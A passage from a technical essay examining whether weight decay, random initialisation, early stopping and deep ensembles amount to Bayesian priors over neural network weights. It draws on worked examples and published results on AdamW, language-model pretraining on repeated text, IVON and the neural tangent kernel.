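$$2\eta c\,\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\eta^2 G^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \eta_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\eta c}}{G}.$$

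This balance depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient, which the Gaussian prior gives no reason to expect.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), measured how decay changes the effective learning rate in the first layer of a ResNet32 trained on CIFAR-100. Without decay, the weights grew, which cut the effective learning rate by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data. With decay, it stayed roughly constant until they lowered the nominal rate. They found that the schedule of effective learning rates accounted for nearly all the improvement in test performance from decay in batch-normalised networks. This explanation doesn't cover weights without a normalisation layer after them. These usually include the weights in a classifier's last layer, where smaller weights do make the class probabilities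 less extreme.

### Adam and AdamW

Many networks, including most language models, use an optimiser that treats each weight differently. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $\hat m$ of its gradient and $\hat v$ of its squared gradient, and moves the weight by $\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. There are two ways to add decay. The first adds the gradient of the L2 penalty to the gradient of the loss before Adam computes its averages:

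$$g'_t = g_t + c\,w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m'_t}{\sqrt{\hat v'_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The primes mark averages that include the penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed the second way, called AdamW, which leaves the penalty out of the averages and shrinks the weights separately:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\, w_t.$$

In the first version, Adam divides the decay by $\sqrt{\hat v'}$ along with the rest of the gradient. If the penalty is small compared with the gradients, a weight with typical gradients of 0.1 therefore decays a hundred times more slowly than one with gradients of 0.001. The resting point is still the MAP estimate, because the average step is zero when the average of $g + cw$ is zero and $\hat v'$ is steady.

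AdamW shrinks all weights by the same fraction but comes to rest somewhere else. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its two terms cancel when the average gradient equals $-\lambda\sqrt{\hat v}\,w$. Setting this beside the gradient of an L2 penalty shows that the weight behaves as if it had a Gaussian prior with variance

$$\frac{1}{N\lambda\sqrt{\hat v}}.$$

This variance differs from weight to weight and depends on the training labels. It also depends on the batch size, because small batches give noisier gradients and so a larger $\hat v$. AdamW therefore does not apply a distribution fixed before seeing the data.

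The two formulas give very different priors. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes $\lambda = 0.1$ as a kind of default for such models. With 200 million training tokens, each counted as one example, the formula for plain gradient descent would give a prior standard deviation of 0.0002. The AdamW formula gives 0.07 for a weight with typical gradients of 0.00001, and 0.007 for one with gradients of 0.001.

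### Equal penalised loss, unequal test error

If weight decay worked by way of the Gaussian prior, two networks with the same penalised loss would have the same posterior density, and the theory would give no reason to prefer either. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet18 classifiers with the same decay coefficient but different initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in all of them after 250 passes through the training data. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. Only large initial learning rates gave the best results.

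A Bayesian could reply that two weight vectors of equal density may lie in regions of very different volume, and that the predictive distribution takes volume into account. This is a fair defence of averaging over the posterior, but it doesn't support the claim that weight decay improves a single network by leading it to the MAP estimate.

D'Angelo and colleagues propose a different mechanism. Once a classifier gets every training image right, it can keep lowering its loss by making the weights larger. The loss then approaches zero, and with it the random variation between the gradients of different batches. Decay stops the growth, so the loss levels off above zero and the gradients stay noisy. They conjecture that this noise steers the network, averaged over its fluctuations, towards a low value of

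$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2\lVert J(w)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the L2 coefficient, $J(w)$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, which depends on $\eta$ and $\lambda$. The last term favours networks whose outputs change little when the weights change. On this account, that term provides most of the regularisation, and the L2 penalty matters mainly because it keeps $\sigma$ from shrinking to zero.

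Their experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, fit this account. Combinations of learning rate and decay with the same product gave similar test errors, and the best product was about 0.005. The formula $\tau^2 = 1/Nc$ does not include the learning rate, so a prior that suits the data at one learning rate should suit it at any other.

Language models are different because many of them train on each piece of text only once and have little chance to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and found almost no gap between its training and test losses even without weight decay. Yet decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final *training* loss. An L2 penalty cannot lower the training loss at the exact minimum, so the improvement must come from how training proceeds. To test this, they trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate at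 each step so that $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$, the effective learning rate appropriate to AdamW, matched that of the runs with decay. The loss curves then coincided throughout training.

The match required 32-bit arithmetic. With bfloat16, a faster and less precise number format, the runs without decay diverged partway through, so decay has another practical use unrelated to beliefs about weights. D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they call it "seldom valuable" in that role. The weaker wording is easier to defend, especially since they did not study truly large models or language models trained repeatedly on the same text.

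### Repeated text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train language models with repeated passes over the same text when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. They used only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, larger models eventually overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each size, the best decay was between 0.8 and 3.2, and larger models always did better. Extrapolating to unlimited size, they estimated a test loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe.

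Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, isolated the effect by changing the decay and leaving the other settings alone. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion weights, for up to 16 passes, and fitted the test loss with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{M}{U}.$$

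$M$ is the number of weights, $U$ the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first. The first three terms describe training on fresh text, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The last term is the cost of overfitting, and its coefficient $P$ falls steeply as decay increases:

| Decay | Overfitting coefficient $P$ | Remaining loss $E$ |
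|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts $P$ by about 70%, but it also raises $E$, which adds to the loss even when no tokens are repeated. Take a model with 250 million weights that processes 800 million tokens. If the tokens are all different, the stronger decay raises the loss given by the fitted formula from 3.27 to 3.32. If they are 100 million tokens repeated eight times, it lowers the loss from 3.68 to 3.45.

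Lovelace and colleagues also tested the formula's recommendations on new models. They trained the best configuration for each decay setting on 250 million distinct tokens, with the largest computing budget they tried for that amount of text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 23.1 with decay of 0.1 and 20.3 with decay of 1.0.

### Does this bring back the regulariser?

Weight decay does regularise in the ordinary sense of the word. Strong decay limits overfitting when text repeats and makes results somewhat worse when text is fresh, as a regulariser should. This is hard to reconcile with the word "never" in the abstract by D'Angelo and colleagues, if it means that decay does not control overfitting.

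But they were making a claim about the mechanism, which the newer results do not settle. Lovelace and colleagues kept the peak learning rate at 0.0002, so a tenfold increase in decay also multiplied the product $\eta\lambda$ by ten and changed the effective learning rate. Kim and colleagues observed that runs with strong decay improve slowly at first and catch up near the end of training, a pattern that D'Angelo and colleagues attribute to a high effective learning rate. The informative experiment would be to run the matching test on repeated text, with no decay and an adjusted learning rate. If overfitting returned, that would show that the penalty itself had been preventing it.

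If weight decay acts as a fixed Gaussian prior, its coefficient should be proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of distinct training tokens. Kim and colleagues did find that the best decay falls as the amount of text grows. But a fixed prior also predicts the same decay for every model size at 200 million tokens, whereas the best value rose fourfold as model size increased.

A prior whose variance shrinks with width does better. The variance calculation for untrained networks supports such a prior, since a unit with more inputs needs smaller weights to keep its signal stable. If the variance is inversely proportional to the width, the coefficient $1/N\tau^2$ should be proportional to the width. The table compares this prediction with the tuned values, using the smallest model as the reference point. Kim and colleagues searched only over doublings of 0.1, so each best value is uncertain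 by nearly a factor of two.

| Weights | Width | Best decay | Predicted from width | Learning rate | Learning rate × best decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 512 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 768 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 1,024 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

The prediction from width is never off by more than a factor of two. The rival explanation, that the product of learning rate and decay is what matters, fits equally well. It predicts the same product in every row, and the actual product varies by only a factor of two. With only four models and a coarse grid, we can't tell which explanation is right.

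Varying the amount of text gives a slightly sharper test. When the number of tokens grew in proportion to the number of weights, the best decay stayed around 0.8. Going from 150 million weights and 200 million tokens to 600 million weights and 800 million tokens doubles the width and quadruples the data, so the width-scaled prior predicts a fall to 0.4, and a fixed prior predicts a fall to 0.2. A prior variance inversely proportional to the total number of weights fits the constant value and the first three rows of the table, but it predicts 7.5 for the largest model, whose best value was 3.2. That model was unusually wide and shallow, which makes the comparison less clear. All these predictions are rough because the models used AdamW, whose decay does not correspond to a fixed prior.

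Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of several independently trained models. For large ensembles, the best recipe used about half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as the best recipe for a single model. This is hard to reconcile with any prior, because planning to train more than one network should not change someone's beliefs about the weights. If decay is instead a tool for controlling overfitting, ensembles may need less of it, since averaging already removes some of the errors that individual models make.

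### Decay that fades with the learning rate

On the newer view, weight decay is there to manage training, so it need not keep pulling the weights towards zero at the end. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) therefore multiplies the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to the highest one, $\eta_t/\eta_{\max}$, so that each step removes a fraction $\lambda\eta_t^2/\eta_{\max}$ of the weights instead of $\lambda\eta_t$. Defazio had earlier proposed the same rule for a different reason.

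An example with one weight shows what this does to the prior. Let the loss be $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-b)^2$, which is smallest at $w = b$. Gradient descent with constant decay converges to

$$\frac{ab}{a+\lambda}.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 1.82. Apte treats the gap between 1.82 and 2 as an unwanted bias. To a Bayesian, 1.82 is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, and the gap is the effect of that prior. Under the scaled rule, decay shrinks faster than the gradient steps, and the weight converges to 2, the maximum likelihood estimate. The proof requires learning rates that fall towards zero, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. In that limit, decay still affects the course of training, but the final weight doesn't reflect a prior.

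Apte tested the rule with Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices that makes each step equally large in every direction in which the averaged gradient acts. Decay clearly matters for Muon. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared the basic version with one that applies decay to all groups of weights, and the second did much better at all three model sizes. Under Muon, constant decay also acts more like a hard limit than a Gaussian. Apte proves, for a simplified version of Muon, that constant decay eventually keeps the largest singular value of each matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input, at or below $1/\lambda$. Lee's flat prior has similar cut-offs, though Lee set them so wide that they hardly mattered.

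In language models with 73 to 932 million weights, scaled decay gave a lower test loss at every size. With scaled decay, the largest model took 264,000 steps to match the best loss that constant decay reached in 374,000, about 30% fewer. The typical size of its weights fell by about 60% from its peak under constant decay but held steady under scaled decay. These results count against reading weight decay as a prior, since weakening the supposed prior late in training helped. They are not conclusive, because Apte used $\lambda = 0.1$ for both rules, so scaled decay shrank the weights less overall, and a smaller constant decay might have given part of the gain. The learning rate also fell only to a tenth of its peak, so some decay remained to the end.

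### Effects on later training

Developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on specific tasks. Han and colleagues found that the best weight decay depends on whether one measures performance before or after fine-tuning. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights at various decay settings and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Before fine-tuning, models with a billion weights, trained on 140 tokens per weight, had a test loss of 2.609 with decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the model with decay of 0.3 performed best and the one with 0.1 performed worst.

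They suggest several reasons, one of which does follow from the form of the penalty. In a language model's attention layers, the product of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, determines how strongly each token draws on the others. An L2 penalty on two matrices acts as a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values. This is the matrix version of the absolute-value penalty in the two-weight network, and it pushes small singular values to zero. Han and colleagues found that decay of 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the query-key product, meaning the number of directions it really uses, while the default of 0.1 left the rank nearly full.

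A second product in the same layers, built from the value and projection matrices, kept almost its full rank even at a weight decay of 1.0. The penalty has the same form for both products, so the difference must come from the data or the course of training. Han and colleagues have not shown that lower rank causes the better fine-tuning. They also found that stronger decay steadily narrowed the gap between training and test loss and made it easier for a linear classifier to identify a text's topic and sentiment from the model's internal values. Any of these three effects, or something else, could explain the better fine-tuning.

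### An optimiser with an explicit prior

Decay can be a prior in the strict sense if the optimiser computes a distribution over weights instead of a point. Improved Variational Online Newton, or IVON, is a mean-field method that does this by adjusting the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian for each weight. As *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) sets it out, the method minimises

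$$N\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\bar\ell(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\Vert\,p(w)\big),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average training loss, $q$ is the approximate posterior and $p$ is the prior. The first term rewards a good fit, averaged over the uncertainty in the weights, and the second penalises moving away from the prior.

For a single weight, one can work out where the decay coefficient comes in. Suppose the average loss is a parabola with curvature $h$ and the prior is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Up to a constant, the terms that contain $\sigma$ are

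$$\frac{N h\,\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2} - \log\sigma.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/\sigma^2 = Nh + 1/\tau^2$. If we define $\delta = 1/N\tau^2$, this becomes

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}},$$

which is IVON's formula. The gradient of the objective with respect to the mean is $N(g + \delta\mu)$, where $g$ is the average gradient of the loss, so $\delta$ also shrinks the mean just as an L2 coefficient would. The prior's precision, $1/\tau^2$, is $N\delta$. This is the textbook formula again, but now the prior determines a spread as well as a point.

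With $N = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.0005$, the prior standard deviation is 0.2. A weight that does not affect the loss has curvature $h = 0$ and keeps that standard deviation, whereas weight decay with gradient descent would slowly drive the weight to zero and give no indication that its value was unknown. A weight with $h = 0.0095$ gets a standard deviation of 0.045.

To estimate the curvature cheaply, IVON draws a random weight $w$ from the current Gaussian, computes the ordinary gradient $\hat g$ there, and forms

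$$\hat h = \hat g\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the gradient tends to increase as $w$ rises above the mean, the loss curves upwards, and the average of $\hat h$ over many draws equals the average curvature. The optimiser then moves the mean in proportion to $(g+\delta\mu)/(h+\delta)$. Like Adam with an L2 penalty, and unlike AdamW, the optimiser divides the decay and the gradient by the same quantity, so the division affects how fast the mean converges but not where.

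Shen, Daheim and colleagues introduced IVON in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) and used it to train GPT-2 and ResNets from scratch. It matched or outperformed Adam with nearly the same amount of computation and gave better estimates of uncertainty. Because IVON is a mean-field method, it can still overestimate the uncertainty of predictions, but a user can compensate by replacing $N$ in the formula for $\sigma$ with a larger number and keeping $\delta$ fixed. This divides all the variances by the same factor and gives a cold posterior, which improved IVON's results in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

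## Does random initialisation act as a prior?

Training starts from random weights, which software usually draws from a distribution centred on zero. These weights look like a draw from a Gaussian prior, but they have a different role. A prior is a factor in the posterior, so it affects the answer regardless of the method or length of the computation. The initial weights only determine where training begins. If the loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it, the starting point doesn't affect the result. In a model with more weights than data, however, the starting point can permanently affect the result, sometimes exactly as a prior would.

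### How people choose the starting weights

The usual recipes come from Glorot and Bengio in 2010 and from Kaiming He and colleagues in 2015. Both chose weight variances that keep signals from vanishing or exploding in the forward pass, and gradients in the backward pass. Without a nonlinearity, stable signals need a variance of one over the fan-in, and stable gradients need one over the fan-out, the number of units that each input feeds. Glorot and Bengio compromised on 2 divided by the sum of the fan-in and fan-out. For ReLU layers, Kaiming He and colleagues used 2 divided by the fan-in.

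In the image classifier's first convolutional layer, He's rule gives a standard deviation of 0.27. Glorot and Bengio's rule gives only 0.058, because it also uses the fan-out, and each input value feeds 576 units. The fan-out matters here only because training sends gradients back through the layer, so someone stating beliefs about image filters would have no reason to consider it.

A good prior and a good initialisation can have very different requirements, as in the two-weight network $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$. A zero-mean Gaussian prior has its highest density at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, but gradient descent cannot train the network from there. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero.

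### Two weights and one data point

Now take a linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with one training example: the input is $(1, 1)$ and the target is 2. The squared-error loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2.$$

Its derivative is the same for both weights, so every step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount, and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value. From a start of $(0.5, -0.3)$, both weights rise by 0.9 and end at $(1.4, 0.6)$. From a general start $(a, b)$, training ends at

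$$w_1 = 1 + \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal draws, the final $w_1$ is normal with mean 1 and variance ½, and $w_2$ is always $2 - w_1$.

A Bayesian would use the same normal distribution as a prior and condition on $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, assuming no noise. The sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are independent, so conditioning on the sum doesn't change the distribution of the difference. The posterior of $w_1$ is therefore normal with mean 1 and variance ½. This is the same distribution as before, so each training run produces an exact sample from the posterior.

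Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented the general result, "sample-then-optimize", at the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). As *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) states it, drawing the weights of an overparameterised linear model from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence on noiseless data is equivalent to sampling from the posterior. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the data constrain. In all other directions the weights keep their initial values, which were drawn from the prior, and a posterior sample also follows the prior there.

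The result is fragile. Suppose $w_2$ has an initial variance of 4 instead of 1. The sum and difference are then correlated, and the exact posterior of $w_1$ has mean 0.4 and variance 0.8. Gradient descent still preserves the difference, so it gives $w_1$ a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25 instead. Making each weight's learning rate proportional to its prior variance fixes this, so the implied prior depends on the optimiser as well as the initialisation. Weight decay also breaks the result. With an L2 coefficient $c$, the loss has a unique minimum at $w_1 = w_2 = 2/(2+c)$, and every run ends there regardless of where it starts.

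The argument also holds in deep networks for weights that never affect the training loss. Weights attached to the black corner pixels of MNIST have a gradient of zero, so without weight decay they stay at their initial values. He's rule gives them a standard deviation of 0.05, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels. In the earlier example of a corrupted image, the input to a first-layer unit would then shift by about 0.25, instead of 5 under a standard normal prior. This may partly explain why Izmailov and colleagues' deep ensembles did better on corrupted images than their Bayesian networks.

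### Noisy labels

Osband and colleagues extended sample-then-optimize to noisy data. Each run adds fresh normal noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the targets and penalises the distance from its own starting weights $w_0$:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i, w) - y_i - \varepsilon_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ the prior variance. In the example above, where both equal 1, the sum $w_1 + w_2$ has a mean of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3 across runs, which matches the posterior. Without the added noise, the variance would be only 2/9. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives this objective for linear models and warns that using it to sample the weights of a neural network may be a very crude approximation.

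### Early stopping

Many practitioners stop training when validation error starts to rise. For example, Grimstad and colleagues describe earlier oil-well models that had six or seven hidden units and used early stopping to combat overfitting. Stopping early keeps the weights near their starting point, much as the penalty on $\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$ does.

To compare the two, take a single direction in the weight space of a linear model. Let the average loss along it be a parabola with curvature $h$ and its minimum at $\hat w$. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to $\hat w$ by $1 - \eta h$, so after $t$ steps

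$$w_t = w_0 + \big[1 - (1-\eta h)^t\big](\hat w - w_0).$$

Training to convergence with the penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}(w-w_0)^2$ gives

$$w = w_0 + \frac{h}{h+c}\,(\hat w - w_0).$$

When the curvature is small, the two fractions are approximately $\eta t h$ and $h/c$, which agree if

$$c = \frac{1}{\eta t}.$$

Training for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to $c = 0.0005$. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, 20,000 steps are about 51 passes through the training images. The weight-decay formula, $\tau^2 = 1/Nc$, gives the implied prior a standard deviation of 0.2, but this prior is centred on the starting point instead of zero. The table shows how much of the distance from its starting point to $\hat w$ the weight covers.

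| Curvature $h$ | Early stopping | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.0005 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.005 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 99% |

Early stopping distinguishes more sharply than a fixed Gaussian prior between directions that the data determine well and those they determine poorly. A penalty would reproduce early stopping exactly only if its coefficient differed between directions and depended on $h$, which comes from the training data. So early stopping is only roughly equivalent to a fixed Gaussian prior. The centre of that prior is arbitrary unless training starts from pre-trained weights.

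Early stopping doesn't give the right spread either. If we stop the two-weight example when two-thirds of the gap to the target has closed, the sum of the weights averages 4/3 across runs, which is the correct posterior mean for $\sigma^2 = 1$. Its variance across runs is 2/9 instead of 2/3, because we added no noise to the targets. Incomplete training can still be good enough for prediction. *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors Using Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that, with objectives designed for sampling, stochastic gradient descent often predicts accurately even when it converges slowly.

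### Very wide networks

A deep network is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one behaves almost as if it were. Each weight has to move so little during training that

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, w_0) + J(x)\,(w - w_0),$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. The products of these derivatives for pairs of inputs, $\Theta(x,x') = J(x)J(x')^\top$, form the neural tangent kernel. Training to convergence on squared error then gives

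$$f_\infty(x^*) = f_0(x^*) + \Theta_*\,\Theta^{-1}\,(y - f_0),$$

where $f_0$ is the network's function before training, and $f_0$ without an argument lists its values on the training inputs. $\Theta$ and $\Theta_*$ hold the kernel values among the training inputs and between them and the new input.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks* that this is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose prior mean is $f_0$. They prove that penalising distance from the starting weights corresponds to noise in the labels. They also prove that wide networks stay close to their linear approximation even with this penalty, which earlier work had assumed. They consider a randomly generated prior mean usually undesirable, and they modify the network to let the user choose another.

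For sample-then-optimize, the random $f_0$ is useful, but it has the wrong distribution. In the wide limit, $f_0$ is a draw from the Gaussian process with the kernel $K$ that the fan-in variances determine. Training uses $\Theta$, which equals $K$ plus contributions from all the layers before the last. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, therefore conclude that ordinary training of a wide network does not sample from a posterior. (The first author is Bobby He, not Kaiming He.)

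The missing variance can be large. For ReLU networks without biases, under the scaling that the theory uses, every layer contributes equally to $\Theta(x,x)$, so with nine hidden layers and an output layer, the initial function has only a tenth of the variance it needs. The effect on predictions is considerable even with one hidden layer. If we train on a single input of length one and test on another at right angles to it, the predictions of independently trained networks have a variance of 0.92, while the posterior variance under $\Theta$ is 1.95.

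The correction is to add a fixed random function to each network:

$$\tilde f(x, w) = f(x, w) + \delta(x), \qquad \delta(x) = J(x)\,w^*.$$

The vector $w^*$ is a second, independent draw of initial weights with the last layer set to zero. Training never changes $\delta$, and the extra computation is negligible. The sum starts as a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$, so in the infinite-width limit each trained network is an exact posterior sample. He and colleagues also prove that, in this limit, the corrected predictions are never more certain than those of an ordinary ensemble.

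More cautious predictions can help or hurt. He and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and NotMNIST images, which belong to none of the ten digit classes. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the corrected ensembles had an error rate over 15% lower than the alternatives. On digits alone, their error was about 0.2% higher. When networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and house numbers, there was no clear difference in how errors related to confidence. For these classification tasks, He and colleagues chose the initial weight variance by validation accuracy, from a few values around Kaiming He's rule, so even this supposed prior depended partly on the data.

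Another option is to train only the last layer, which makes the model exactly linear in the weights that change. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) uses this equivalence to draw posterior samples. The hidden layers then never learn features. The last layer may also have too few weights to fit every label, which the noiseless result requires. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) notes that the last layer alone often fails the corresponding condition.

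That condition comes from a theorem by Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*. They train one network normally, replace it with its linear approximation at the trained weights, and run gradient descent on this linear model from many random starts. The approach works with networks of ordinary width and keeps the features they have learned. But the kernel now depends on the training labels, so the corresponding prior does too.

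### Comparing trained networks with a posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on ordinary training in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent). They compared the probability that training from a random start ends at a particular function with the probability that a network with random weights computes that function, given that the network labels every training image correctly.

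To make this measurable, they reduced each task to two classes and identified a function with its labels on a small test set. Their main task was to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times, each time from a new random initialisation, and stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors. Then they counted how often each function appeared.

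The other probability is much harder to estimate, because a network with randomly drawn weights would practically never get all 10,000 training labels right. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian process limit instead of sampling weights. They treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1, drew a million samples from the exact posterior of the Gaussian process, and took the signs of the sampled values.

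For the most common functions, the two estimates typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of $10^{-30}$. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both found accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Results were similar, though often less close, with other optimisers and on clothing images, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because random weights already favour simple functions, and that SGD contributes much less.

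The main objection is that they never sampled the posterior of a finite-width network, which can learn features. For the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, they needed a second approximation (expectation propagation), and the match was less close. They acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when sampling finite networks by Monte Carlo.

The tasks were also easy. Mingard and colleagues observed that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a function is approximately a product of 100 error rates, one per image. Two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same few digits would therefore agree on most functions, whether or not one was sampling the other's posterior. The agreement weakened when they made the task harder by randomising 20% of the training labels. Test error was then 13.4% for trained networks and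 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks'.

Agreement within a factor of ten also allows differences that practitioners care about. With the Adam optimiser, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the posterior does not depend on batch size. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects and agree that they matter for tuning.

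### Sampling through gradient noise

The initial weights play no role in a different account of training as Bayesian inference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate. The weights first approach a minimum, then keep moving around it because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. With suitable settings, their long-run distribution approximates the posterior. A penalty in the loss, as in weight decay, represents the prior.

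However, the noise would need the right form. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow the equation of a standard posterior sampler if the covariance of its gradients were constant and equal in all directions, but in real networks it is neither. Even samplers that add the correct noise lack firm guarantees. *From Global to Local* (2025) finds that existing convergence theorems often do not cover loss landscapes with as many flat directions as those of neural networks.

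### Deep ensembles

The most common practical use of random starts is the deep ensemble, which averages the class probabilities of several copies of a network. Each copy is trained from its own initial draw, usually with its own random order of training images. In a linear model with weight decay, all the copies would end up identical, but deep networks have many separate minima, so the starting point can still determine which one training reaches. Fort and colleagues attributed the success of ensembles to the variety of minima their members reach.

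Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. The formula for an ensemble's prediction resembles the Bayesian predictive distribution, but it gives every trained network equal weight, and those weights aren't derived from a prior and a likelihood. The result from He and colleagues supports the sceptics, since even ensembles of infinitely wide networks do not sample from a posterior. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Izmailov, however, argued in 2020 that ensembles approximate the predictive distribution. An approximation can be good without using exact posterior samples.

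Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and argue that the averaging is exactly Bayesian, under a prior learned from the data. Suppose we can choose any prior, and pick one that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. This average is highest only when the prior puts all its probability on the weight vectors with the highest likelihood. Since these all have the same likelihood, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. An ensemble of ten such networks, with a probability of one tenth each, is therefore both the prior and the posterior.

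The proof is correct, but it justifies less than the title suggests. A prior that puts all its probability on one best-fitting network has the same marginal likelihood, so the argument gives no reason to prefer ten networks to one. The proof also requires the networks to fit equally well. If two of them have average training losses of 0.0010 and 0.0012 on 50,000 images, their log likelihoods differ by 10, and Bayes' rule would give the first about 22,000 times the weight of the second, whereas an actual ensemble weights them equally.

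The learned prior also gives zero probability to every weight vector outside the ensemble. Given another 50,000 labelled images, a Bayesian with this prior could only reweight the same ten networks, whereas anyone using an ensemble in practice would retrain them.

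## Can a prior over weights be learned from data?

A prior can be learned from data, but useful methods restrict what the data can change. Without restrictions, the prior with the highest marginal likelihood puts all its probability on networks that already fit the training set, as the argument about deep ensembles showed. Some methods use the training set to fit only a few numbers, such as the prior's variance. Others base the prior on trained networks, an earlier task or a collection of related datasets.

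### Choosing the variance by marginal likelihood

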